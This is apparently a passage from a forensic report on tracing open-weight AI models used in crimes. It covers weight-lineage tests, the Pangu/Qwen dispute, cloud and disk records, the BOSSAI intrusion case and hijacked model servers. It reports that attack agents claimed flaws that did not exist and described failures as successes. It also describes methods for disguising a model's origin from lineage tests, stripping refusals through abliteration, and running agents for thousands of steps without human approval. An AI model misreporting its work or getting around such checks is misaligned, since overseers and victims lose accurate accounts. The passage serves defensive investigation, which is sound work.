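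The tested model most like one found on a seized disk was Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral. The test linked it to Llama 2 70B with an equally tiny p-value. Two other models of the same shape, Llama 3.1 70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, showed no significant link, with p-values of 0.57 and 0.54.

The error rate holds whatever the suspect did to the seized model, because only the known base has to meet the test's assumptions. A defendant therefore could not blame a match on unusual fine-tuning. The main assumption is that the base model's training treated all hidden units alike, as common training methods do. Zhu and colleagues also trained two almost identical models on the same data from different random starts, and the test did not falsely match them.

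An examiner who doesn't know which base model to suspect has to compare the seized model with many candidates. With 200 candidates and a threshold of 0.001 for each comparison, the chance of at least one false match is about 18%. Keeping that chance below 5% requires a threshold of 0.00025, which takes either at least 3,999 reorderings or the faster version of the test.

### How rearranging weights can hide a model's origin

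A suspect can also shuffle hidden units. Suppose one unit multiplies its input by 3 and the next layer multiplies the result by 2, while a second unit uses 5 and 1. For an input of 1, together they contribute 3 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 11. Swapping the units gives 5 × 1 + 3 × 2, which is still 11. The model's answers stay the same, but the weights in the file are in a different order. Each layer of Llama 2 7B has 11,008 hidden units, and the number of ways to order them has almost 40,000 digits. In some models, the suspect can also double a unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones without changing the answers.

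*FNF* (2026) warns that such changes let a copied model evade direct comparison of weights. Thakur and Khoury shuffled the hidden units in fine-tuned versions of four well-known models with seven or eight billion weights. Cosine similarity, a standard measure of how closely two lists of numbers line up, fell by more than 93%. The exact test of Zhu and colleagues also fails on shuffled copies, which look unrelated to the original. Rearrangement can therefore hide a true match without making false matches more likely.

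Thakur and Khoury get round this by comparing something that shuffling cannot change. Write W_in for a layer's incoming weights and W_out for its outgoing ones. A shuffle P turns them into P W_in and W_out Pᵀ, and when the examiner multiplies the two, the shuffle cancels:

W_out Pᵀ P W_in = W_out W_in = M

In trained models generally, M has a strong pattern along its diagonal, which makes unrelated models look slightly alike. They therefore subtract it:

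R = M − (tr(M)/d) I

Here tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries, d is the width of the matrix, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The lineage score is the cosine similarity of the two models' R matrices, averaged over the layers. Identical models score 1, and unrelated models score about 0.

They tested the score on 52 pairs of very small networks and 45 pairs of language models with about 30 million weights. In both sets it separated every descendant from every independent or distilled model. For the language models the averages were:

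| Relation to the base model | Average lineage score |
|---|---|
| Quantized | 0.999 |
| Low-rank adapter merged into the weights | 0.998 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.980 |
| Pruned by 30–70% | 0.937 |
| Independently trained | 0.003 |
| Distilled into fresh weights | 0.002 |

Shuffling the hidden units of the larger public models changed their scores by less than one part in ten million.

Thakur and Khoury also compared Llama 2 7B with ten public models of the same shape. Its chat version and Vicuna, both descendants, scored above 0.99. CodeLlama, a descendant with much more additional training, scored 0.336. The seven unrelated models all scored below 0.00005 according to the paper's text, but its table lists one at 0.0004. Both figures are far below CodeLlama's score.

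The gap is convincing, but the formal error rate is weak. The method calls a model related if it scores higher than every independent model in a comparison group. With n independent models, the p-value is at most 1/(n + 1), or 0.125 for seven models. Reaching 0.001 would require 999 independently trained models of the same shape, and nobody has that many. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by using shuffled copies, which take almost no compute to make.

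A suspect could also alter the model specifically to lower its score. On the very small networks, Thakur and Khoury pushed a descendant's score down to the threshold, which reduced performance by 1.5%. Pushing it reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12%. They did not try this on large models. Rotating the coordinates that all the layers share would also destroy the signal. They argue that this would change the output of ordinary language models, which have learned scaling numbers between the layers, but in models like Llama a suspect can first multiply those numbers into the next layer's weights so that the rotation leaves the output unchanged.

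A second test by Zhu and colleagues handles shuffling differently. Layers in Llama and similar models have two sets of incoming weights, called gate and up, and multiply their results unit by unit, so anyone who reorders one set has to reorder the other in the same way. The test pairs the two models' units by their gate values, pairs them again by their up values, and measures whether the pairings agree. It still linked Vicuna to Llama 2 after the researchers had retrained any one of Vicuna's 32 blocks of hidden units from scratch. It also works on models of different sizes, and showed which layers Meta had kept when it cut Llama 3.1 8B down to make Llama 3.2 3B. The result is not guaranteed to be a valid p-value, but it behaved like one on 141 pairs of unrelated models.

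Zhang and Goldstein reconstruct the rearrangement. They start with the embedding table, which holds a list of n numbers for each token, and find the rotation that best turns one model's table into the other's. They then find the reordering closest to that rotation. Their score, c, measures how well the two agree and is n for a perfect match. For unrelated models, approximately,

ln p ≤ ln(n!) − c²/2

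The first term, ln(n!), accounts for the search through all n! possible reorderings. In one experiment, researchers gave a small Qwen model a new vocabulary and a blank embedding table, then trained it further. With n = 896, ln(n!) is about 5,199. After 1.6 billion tokens, c was 94.5, so c²/2 was 4,465, below ln(n!), and the result was not significant. After 12 billion tokens, c had risen to 325.9, so c²/2 was about 53,100 and p was about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶. During training, the rest of the model had shaped the new table back into the old arrangement.

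| Test | Works after shuffling | Works on models of different sizes | Basis for the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, exact test | No | No | Exact p-value |
| Zhu and colleagues, gate and up test | Yes | Yes | Behaviour on 141 unrelated pairs |
| Thakur and Khoury | Yes | No | Number of independent models available |
| Zhang and Goldstein | Yes | Yes | Approximate bound from theory |

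### Finding the model's place in a family tree

These tests establish that two models are related, but not which one came from the other. A seized model related to Llama could come straight from Meta's release or from a version that someone else had already trained for hacking. In a treaty dispute, that difference could determine who was responsible for the harmful training.

Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, propose a way to work out the order. Fine-tuning on a task raises the probability that a model assigns to examples of that task, and models derived from it inherit most of the increase. For two models f and m and a task τ, they calculate

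δ_τ(f → m) = average over examples of [S_m − S_f]

where S is a model's average log-probability per token. If f is the parent of m, δ should be large for the one task that separates them and close to zero for the rest. If f is the grandparent, two tasks should stand out, and if f is the child, the difference should be negative. The method scores every possible parent and child, then picks the tree with the highest total.

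On 25 family trees built from three base models and seven tasks, this method named the right parent 74% of the time when the researchers used the actual fine-tuning examples, while guessing would be right about 17% of the time in a tree of seven models. A seized disk may well hold those examples. But the method assumes that the examiner knows every task and has every model in the tree, and it does not allow for merged models. Hugging Face has so many edited models that an examiner could rarely be sure none was missing from the tree.

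Developers can make this work easier by adding marks in advance. *LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026) describes marks that an examiner reads from the model's weights rather than its output. Each developer in a chain of derived models has a secret key, which selects groups of weights and gives each weight a plus or minus sign. The signed sum of each group encodes one bit of the mark, 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. The developer adjusts the weights slightly until each sum has the correct sign by a safe margin. Later training flips a bit only if it changes the group's weights enough to move their sum across zero.

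Zhang and colleagues put 32-bit marks into three small models with up to 1.3 billion weights. After three rounds of full fine-tuning on medical, legal or mathematical texts, with a new mark added each time, they recovered every bit of every mark. Reducing the weights to four bits each left at least 29 of the 32 bits correct. Setting 60% of the weights to zero left 27 correct in the worst case, and very aggressive fine-tuning left 25.

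The test accepts a mark if at least 24 of the 32 bits match, and it gave one false acceptance in 200 trials with wrong keys. That is about the number expected by chance, since 32 coin tosses give 24 or more heads 0.35% of the time. A threshold of 28 bits would cut the false acceptance rate to about 1 in 100,000 and still accept the four-bit models, but it would reject some of the heavily pruned ones.

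The bigger problem for a court is that the key selects weights by their position. A suspect could move the marked weights by shuffling the hidden units, and Zhang and colleagues did not test this. An examiner with the original model could restore the order using one of the lineage tests. That test would itself prove the ancestry, but the mark could still show which of several related releases the suspect had started from.

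### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

A 2025 dispute showed that a claim about a model's ancestry can be hard to settle even when everyone has the weights. Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. A few days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building the model from Qwen-2.5 14B, made by its competitor Alibaba. The accusation appeared in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), which alleged that Huawei had copied Qwen's weights into a mixture-of-experts model and continued training, a practice known as upcycling.

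Their method calculates the standard deviation of the weights in each of four matrices in every layer. This gives four curves across the layers, and the researchers calculated how closely the curves of two models correlate. For Pangu and Qwen, the four correlations ranged from 0.867 to 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models they compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7, though some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9. They also showed that a Qwen model known to be upcycled had kept much of its parent's pattern.

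Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on 5 July. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that the lab said Pangu did not come from further training of another company's model. The lab said it had developed and trained Pangu independently, and that Pangu was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. Yicai Global reports that the lab also acknowledged referring to other open-source code and said it had followed the relevant standards. This acknowledgement fits either account, because a developer can reuse another company's code without its weights. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder notes that an archived copy survives.

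The correlation is a reasonable ground for suspicion. On a standard benchmark that Zhang and Goldstein cite, the same measure caught 99.2% of derived models with a false-positive rate of 1%. But twelve models form 66 pairs, so even at a 1% rate there is a real chance that at least one unrelated pair would match by coincidence. The measure also discards the positions of the hidden units, which give the exact test its power. Two companies might produce similar curves just by using similar designs and training settings.

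In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) later compared more than 110 pairs of models. They found that the accusers' measure gave values close to 1 for models with a shared base, and at least 0.999 for nine versions fine-tuned in the usual way. However, its scores for unrelated models overlapped with those for different-sized models from the same series. Pangu's score of 0.927 is lower than the scores of ordinary fine-tuned models. The accusers could reply that they would expect a lower score because Huawei reported training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

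An ordinary significance test on the correlation would not settle whether two models are related either. A correlation of 0.5 between two unrelated 48-layer models has a p-value of about 0.0003 if the layers count as independent observations. By that standard, many of the pairs HonestAGI treated as normal would count as related.

A test that matches individual units or layers could give better evidence, and anyone can attempt one because both companies published their weights. Huawei could also release copies saved early in training, which should look almost random if the model was trained from scratch. Zhang and Goldstein, whose paper came out after the dispute, list Pangu Pro MoE among models of "unclear origin".

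### What a match cannot prove

Every lineage test needs the weights, so a suspect who deletes or encrypts them leaves nothing to compare. The tests also fail if someone trains a new model from random starting weights, even on the base model's own answers. Zhu and colleagues count such a distilled model as independent. But not all distilled models are independent, because some developers start them from the base model's weights. DistilGPT2 began that way, and Zhu and colleagues' gate and up test linked it to GPT-2.

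Comparing weights would help in a dispute over a model that writes like Claude. The comparison would find no relationship if a Chinese lab had only trained the model on Claude's answers, but it should find a match if the lab had stolen Claude's weights. Because Claude's weights are private, Anthropic would have to run the test itself or let a neutral body do it.

A match with a popular base model is also weak evidence of who committed a crime, because many innocent people have copies of the same model. The police would have much stronger evidence if they found the suspect's own fine-tuned version on a server used in the crime, because identical file hashes would link that server to the suspect's computer.

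If the two copies differed only slightly, examiners would need a finer measure than most lineage tests provide. Chen and colleagues propose a measure that compares the main directions in each weight matrix. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B once on 10% of an instruction dataset and once on all of it. The first version's similarity to the base model was 0.976 and the second's was 0.889, while three older measures gave at least 0.998 for both. Chen and colleagues designed the measure to study how training changes a model, and its error rate for matching two private copies is unknown.

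### What a court or inspectorate would need

Thakur and Khoury warn that their score is "not a legal determination", and that examiners should combine it with release records, other metadata and human review. They also caution that a threshold based on a few independent models can look more precise than it is. A court would need at least the following before it relied on a lineage test:

- **An unbroken record of the seized disk.** The police should hash the disk when they seize it, work only on copies and log everyone who handles them. Otherwise the defence can argue that someone planted or altered the model.
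- **An authentic reference copy.** It should come from the developer or a dated archive, with its own hash, because copies on sharing sites may be modified or mislabelled.
- **A test chosen in advance.** The examiner should fix the candidate models, the software and the threshold before looking at the result.
- **Error rates from blind trials.** These should use models of similar size and design to the seized one, including unrelated models trained on similar data and descendants that someone has tried to disguise.
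- **A chance for the defence to repeat the test.** This is easier than with most physical evidence, since both sides can have perfect copies of the files.

The blind trials matter because a p-value accounts only for matches that arise by chance. Even a p-value of 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶ does not account for a technician comparing the wrong file or a bug in the software. If a laboratory mixes up files once in 10,000 cases, it will report false matches at roughly that rate, however small the p-value. None of the lineage studies measures this kind of error.

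An international inspectorate might have a harder task than a police laboratory, because a state could let inspectors into a data centre but forbid them to copy the weights. Zhang and Goldstein's test would suit such a visit because it compares one pair of matrices at a time, without running the model, and works on modest hardware. The inspectors would still have to establish that the files they were shown were the ones in use. They could send their own prompts to the live service and check that the inspected model assigned the same probabilities to the replies.

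## Traces left by downloads, rented computers and hosting

An attacker who runs an open-weight model privately still has to get the weights, find a computer that can run them and connect the model to the software that carries out the attack. Most of these steps leave records with someone, as they would for any other program. The records rarely contain the model's output, such as a phishing letter, but they can connect a person with a model, a machine and a date.

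| Step | What it can leave behind | Who has it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download | Network address, time, file name, sometimes an account | Model-sharing site | Up to the site |
| Rental | Customer details, type of machine, dates, login addresses | Cloud company | Up to the company, unless a law sets a minimum |
| Payment | Card, bank account or cryptocurrency wallet | Bank or payment company; a public ledger for most cryptocurrencies | At least five years at American and European banks; permanently on a public ledger |
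| Set-up | Commands, settings, access keys | The disk of the owned or rented machine | Until someone deletes it, and sometimes longer |
| Traffic between agents, model and targets | Addresses, times and volumes | Hosts, internet providers, the attacked organisation | Often only weeks or months |
| Use | Prompts, replies, copies of the model | The disk, and working memory while the machine is on | Until someone deletes it or switches the machine off |

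### What a download record is worth

*Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that the Beijing company published the model's weights on Hugging Face on 27 July 2026. Hugging Face normally requires an account only for "gated" models, whose developers want users to accept terms or give contact details. For other models, the site may have only the downloader's network address and the time of the download. If the attacker downloaded the weights straight to a rented machine, that address belongs to the cloud company, so the investigator also needs the cloud company's records to identify the customer.

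A download record for a model as popular as gpt-oss-120b is weak evidence, since nearly all of its users are presumably innocent. But attackers often want a version modified to stop it refusing requests, which may have only a few hundred downloads. Investigators who recover the name of such a version from an attack server have good reason to ask the site hosting it for the IP addresses that downloaded it.

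Attackers can avoid the original download site by using a mirror in another country or a file-sharing network. An investigator can join a public file-sharing group and record other members' IP addresses, but only while they are sharing the file. A copy passed on a memory stick leaves no network record. None of these methods changes the file's contents, so if police later find a copy on a suspect's disk, its hash will still match the original release.

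### How much hardware a model needs

The weights of a model take up roughly this much memory:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

A model with 9 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes 4.5 GB. It fits on an ordinary laptop and downloads in six minutes at 100 megabits per second. An attacker who finds such a model good enough doesn't need to rent a computer, so there is no rental or payment to trace.

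Kimi K3 is at the other extreme. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters with 4-bit weights, which comes to 1.4 TB. The actual files are somewhat larger, because the 4-bit format also stores a shared scaling number for each block of weights, and the model has other parts, such as the one that processes images. The cloud company Hyperstack measured its download of the model at 1.56 TB. Many data-centre processors have 80 GB of memory, so the model needs at least 20 of them. These processors usually come eight to a machine, so in practice an attacker would rent three machines, for a total of 24 processors.

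That still leaves limited room for working memory, which stores the text the model is processing. Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes a user's set-up with 16 newer processors, which have 2,256 GB in total and leave about 700 GB free. Moonshot recommends 64 or more processors for efficient service, according to Hyperstack. With newer hardware, however, a single machine can hold the model. The model card lists a Dell server with Nvidia B300 processors as compatible, and eight of those processors have more than 2 TB in total.

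A patient attacker could use much less hardware. K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, or about 52 GB of weights, but it needs different ones for different tokens, so the computer has to store the whole model. A server with 2 TB of ordinary memory that delivers 400 GB a second could write at most about eight tokens a second. A desktop computer that read the weights from a fast solid-state drive, at 7 GB a second, would take around seven seconds per token. At that speed, a 400-token phishing letter would take about 50 minutes, and considerably longer in practice because K3 always writes out its reasoning first. An attacker might accept that for one letter, but it would be too slow for a team of agents attacking hundreds of organisations.

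Hardware therefore helps investigators mainly when an attacker uses a very large model quickly or on a large scale. If they knew an attack had used K3, they could ask cloud companies which customers had rented enough processor memory on the right dates and had downloaded about 1.5 TB shortly beforehand. Many legitimate businesses would match, so the search would only produce a list of candidates. A cloud company would have nothing useful to search for if the attack had used a 9-billion-parameter model.

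Rental records also don't cover anyone who owns the hardware. A criminal who buys two dozen data-centre processors probably leaves a sales record with a dealer, but a government or a large company may already have thousands. At 700 watts each, 24 processors draw about 17 kilowatts, which would not stand out in a data centre. The absence of a rental record would therefore prove very little in a dispute between states.

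### Rules on identifying cloud customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal implemented an executive order that President Trump had signed in January 2021. Companies would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and network addresses, and make their foreign resellers do the same.

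They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models with abilities useful for cyberattacks. This requirement would not have covered most people who self-host a model, because they run one that someone else trained. The department had not finished the rule when the administration changed in January 2025, and Trump then revoked the 2023 order behind the reporting requirement. Unless a final rule takes effect, American cloud companies can largely decide for themselves how carefully to check their customers.

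India has stricter requirements. In 2022, its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, directed data centres, cloud companies and sellers of virtual private servers to record customers' validated names and addresses, their rental dates and the network addresses assigned to them. Providers must keep these details for at least five years after the customer leaves, and system logs for 180 days. China's Cybersecurity Law requires users to give their real identities for services such as internet access and domain registration, and requires network operators to keep logs for at least six months.

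The European Union has focused on access to records. Its e-evidence regulation, which applies from 18 August 2026, lets authorities in one member state order a hosting company in another to hand over data, normally within ten days. Authorities can therefore get existing records faster, but the regulation does not require companies to find out who their customers are.

An attacker can rent a machine in whichever country has the weakest identity checks, so one country's rules may mostly move the problem abroad. Attackers can also use stolen identities or pay someone to open the account. These methods cost money and create evidence, since the person who opened the account may talk to the police and most cryptocurrency payments remain on a public ledger. Customer identification would probably catch careless attackers and hinder the rest, but it does little against someone who takes over a genuine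 customer's machine.

Investigators also have to act before the records disappear. Amazon's cloud, for example, gives customers 90 days of account history by default, while Google's keeps records of administrative actions for 400 days. In the United States, investigators can require a provider to preserve any records it still has while they seek a court order. This requirement lasts 90 days and can be extended once.

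### What remains on the disk

If police can examine the computer itself, they may recover much more than network records would show. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026) examined three popular programs for running models locally. LM Studio has a chat window, Ollama runs a model as a server that other programs can use, and llama.cpp is a command-line tool. For each program, Murtuza copied the disk of a clean Windows or Linux machine, installed the program, sent ten prompts and shut the machine down, then copied the disk again and compared the two copies.

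| Program and mode of use | Prompts in the saved history | Replies in the saved history |
|---|---|---|
| LM Studio, chat window | All | All |
| Ollama, command line | All | None |
| Ollama, through another program | None | None |
| llama.cpp, prompt in the launch command | All | None |
| llama.cpp, interactive session | None | None |

Attackers who use AI agents mostly fall into the third row, because an agent program contacts the model directly instead of typing on the command line. Ollama's server log may still show when each request arrived, and can include the full text if the user has turned on detailed logging. LM Studio separately archives requests from other programs, and that archive would be an obvious place to look for an agent's prompts.

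The disk can also show which model the suspect used. Ollama stores model files under their SHA-256 hashes, along with a list of the files that make up each model. An examiner can compare these hashes with those of a reference copy, which must be in the same compressed format because quantization changes the hash. LM Studio's folder names show the publisher and model name even if the user renames the weights file, and some of these folders can remain after the weights are deleted. If the suspect has modified the model, the examiner can use lineage tests.

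LM Studio may also keep text from documents that a user gave the model to read. In the phishing case, an attacker who pasted in a genuine company email as a template might have left a copy of it on the disk.

These results apply to users who hid nothing. Someone hiding their use could store the models on an encrypted drive, start the computer from a removable disk or delete the chat histories. An interactive llama.cpp session may leave its prompts only in working memory, so police who find the machine running should copy its memory before they switch it off. Murtuza suggests that choosing llama.cpp could be a sign of technical skill and an effort to avoid leaving evidence. The inference seems weak, because many enthusiasts use the program for its speed.

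The study does not cover cloud servers, where most people would have to run a model as large as K3. A cloud company normally erases a rented disk and reuses it after the rental ends. To get the files, investigators would have to find the machine while the attacker was still renting it, or find a backup.

### The BOSSAI case

The security company Acronis found such a machine in 2026. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes a system of 12 AI agents that one operator used against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, including banks, universities and emergency services. Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026) adds that nine of the agents were active and that the researchers watched for 12 days.

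The operator used commercial models to build the system, but these models repeatedly refused to look for security flaws or exploit them. Chinese open models from commercial developers also refused, and their output included lectures on cyber law. The operator therefore ran "abliterated" models locally, which are open-weight models modified to remove their tendency to refuse. These were less capable, and the operator's limited hardware reduced their performance further.

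Acronis could read the agents' conversations even though no provider would have had a log of the prompts to these local models. The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026) explains that the researchers came across a server that looked like a badly configured development system but was the operator's attack platform. Its more than 90,000 files included the agents' conversations, the operator's command history, hacking tools, passwords and victims' data. From this evidence, Acronis concluded with high confidence that the operator was one person in Hualien City, Taiwan. After the July intrusion into Taiwanese government systems, by contrast, Dream had the attackers' files but could not tell which model they had used.

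The files also show that an agent's own account of an attack can be wrong. Some agents reported flaws that did not exist or described failed attempts as successes, according to Radar Digital. At Taiwan's national disaster-response centre, a scanning tool reported a critical flaw that was not there. The agents collected data or gained access at only about ten of the hundreds of organisations they targeted. Investigators therefore need to check such files against the victims' records before saying what an attacker stole. The Hacker News notes that even Acronis's summary refers to stolen medical data, while Acronis's detailed account of a Taipei patient platform says only that the records were exposed.

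Taiwanese investigators reached BOSSAI while looking into an unlicensed funeral business in Taoyuan. 詹 (2026), in *非法殯葬業者勾結駭客 AI入侵消防系統截聽救護通訊*, reports that the case came to light after the operator of the business clashed with a bereaved family in September. According to 報新聞's *駭入消防救護系統、截聽派遣無線電搶喪葬生意 中壢警溯源再逮4人2人羈押* (2026), the police wanted to know how the operator learned of deaths so quickly. They examined unusual connections in the logs of the emergency dispatch systems, compared them with traces of internet use and other digital evidence, and identified three suspected hackers. A fourth man had allegedly sold the operator radios for listening to fire-service channels.

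張 (2026), in *駭客入侵消防救護系統！賣OHCA資訊協助殯葬業搶大體 桃園消防局：已調整安全機制*, reports an allegation by Taiwan's Investigation Bureau that the three men ran BOSSAI through rented servers abroad, broke into dispatch systems from April onwards and sold information about cardiac arrests to funeral businesses. Investigators searched homes in Hualien, Kaohsiung and Taoyuan between 10 and 13 November and seized computers and phones. A court ordered two of the suspects detained.

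The police inquiry was two months old when Acronis published its findings on 4 November. It relied on the victims' logs and the buyer of the stolen data, so investigators did not need to know which AI model the hackers had used. This supports the view that ordinary detective work can find people who use open-weight models. But the attacks had begun seven months before the searches, so a foreign host that kept logs for only six months would have lost its records of the earliest attacks by then.

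Acronis describes one operator, while the authorities suspect three hackers. Files on a server show what someone did with an account, but several people may share that account. Radar Digital cautions that neither Acronis nor the police have shown that the three men took part in every attack from the BOSSAI server, and no court has convicted them.

Other operators have also left their files exposed. CloudSEK, another security company, found an attacker's whole home directory on an open web server, along with evidence that the attacker directed a group of AI agents over Telegram. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* reports that encryption certificates linked the exposed machine in the finance ministry attack to two more servers, one of which controlled the attacker's malware. A careful operator would close the directory and use a different certificate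 on each server.

### Open servers and innocent hosts

Many people who run models for legitimate reasons also leave their servers open. An investigation by SentinelLABS and Censys found 175,000 Ollama servers on the public internet in 130 countries, as OffSeq's *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* reports. They were on home networks as well as in data centres. Cisco Talos had earlier found just over 1,100, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of LLM servers left exposed online*. The difference between the counts is weak evidence of growth, because Talos had used only a quick search of Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices.

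These scans can help investigators because anyone can list the models on an open Ollama server. However, the scans miss models on private networks or behind a password, where a careful attacker would put them. The open servers are more useful to attackers, who can use the models on them without renting anything.

*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an attack tool that automatically searches the internet for open model servers and has the models plan break-ins, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. Each server's owner pays for the computing, while the attackers remain anonymous and avoid account bans. Symantec caught the tool in the summer of 2026 with a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The honeypot received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but most came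 from people looking for open servers or trying stolen keys, so the total is not a count of hijackings.

Zenity, another security company, made a similar finding to Symantec's. It recorded nearly 10,000 attack attempts with its own decoys, and its *Proof Over Prediction* reports that attackers were using hijacked AI servers against other organisations without the owners' knowledge. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes how, on 19 March 2026, someone connected to a decoy Ollama server and gave the model access to more than 150 hacking tools.

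The person who hijacks a server may also sell access to it. Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* describes criminal marketplaces that resell stolen model access at a discount. An investigator might have to trace the activity through the server's owner, the thief and the reseller to find the attacker. Criminals can also use stolen cloud passwords to start new machines at a victim's expense. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports a Google warning about such thefts, which can cost a business $100,000 within minutes.

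Suppose an investigator traces the prompts for an attack to a hijacked server. The customer renting it has a genuine contract and paid with a genuine card, and the server's disk holds a copy of the model used in the attack. This evidence is accurate, but it implicates the wrong person, and in a treaty dispute it could implicate the wrong country. Customer-identification rules would not help, because the cloud company would have correctly identified its customer.

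Hijacking carries a risk for the attackers too, because they have to send their prompts to a machine they know little about. Symantec's honeypot captured the tool's full instructions and about 74 tool definitions. A day later, it received a request from another address that included a script for installing cryptocurrency-mining software. The honeypot captured much of what a provider log would contain, but the attackers changed addresses between requests, and Symantec did not identify them.

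An investigator who finds attack prompts on a server should therefore check whether it was open to the internet at the time and where the requests came from. LM Studio's server logs, for instance, include the addresses of other devices that connect. A sudden rise in the owner's bill would suggest a hijacking, while attack tools or stolen files on the owner's own computer would suggest the owner was involved. But a guilty owner could leave a server open on purpose and blame a stranger. With so many open servers, that excuse would be plausible, and it might be impossible to disprove without connection logs.

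## How far open-weight models lag, and what the lag is worth

An investigator with no download record, rental account or seized disk can still use the difficulty of the attack as evidence. If the attack was beyond every open-weight model, that suggests the attacker used a closed provider. How often this helps depends on the capability lag, which is the time open models take to match closed ones. Recent estimates range from about two to ten months.

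### How to measure a lag in months

The simplest way to measure the lag is to count the days from when a closed model first matched or beat an open model's score to when the open model's weights became public. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. When Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the lag was 64 days, counted from the day Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score.

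The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. By 3 December it was 93 days. If the next leading open model came three months after K3.1 Pro and also started 64 days behind, the lag would grow from 64 to about 154 days before that release, and average about 109. A lag averaged over time is therefore longer than a lag at release, even for the same models. The lag at release also varies a lot. By Raschka's count, it was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo.

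Another method measures the time between the first closed model passing a given benchmark score and the first open model passing it. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several such scores on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed them on 20 January 2025, 4.3 months later. This method comes closest to what an investigator needs, because it measures how long an ability was available only through a company's service. But it only works for scores that an open model has already passed.

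### General ability

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it found that open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. For a while there was no gap, when the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

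In May 2026 Epoch AI put open-weight models' average lag since January at four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag may not have grown, because four months is well inside the earlier estimate's interval and Epoch had changed its method from averaging over levels of ability to averaging over days.

The estimated lag depends on when two scores count as equal. Epoch treated an open model as having caught up unless the closed model was significantly better. When it required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose from four months to six. For example, Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so by score alone K2.6 was at least five months behind. But the range also includes the score of Claude Opus 4.6, a February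 2026 model that scored 155.3. If K2.6 was really as good as Opus 4.6, it was only two and a half months behind.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests on GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which is a lag of six months. CAISI's individual results show how much the choice of benchmark matters:

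| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (public science questions) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 92.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public software problems) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 89.6% |
| PortBench (CAISI's non-public test of translating programs between languages) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 80.1% |

On the science questions alone, there appears to be no lag, partly because all three models score close to the maximum, which leaves little room for a better model to stand out. Developers can also train on public questions, by accident or to raise their scores. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that no developer had seen.

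A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, which timed each score separately, found the same pattern on a larger scale. Open models were 4–6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8–10 months behind on the eight private ones. The private figure is probably a better guide to unfamiliar work, but it may be somewhat too high. Some testers run Chinese models through outside hosts to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. Testers also tend to try more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky early score.

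### Hacking ability

A treaty inspector would care more about the lag in particular abilities than about the average lag. Researchers have measured it most thoroughly in hacking. In July 2026 AISI compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models on two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for people with little security training to ones for experts with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

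The other test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to stay focused through a long task.

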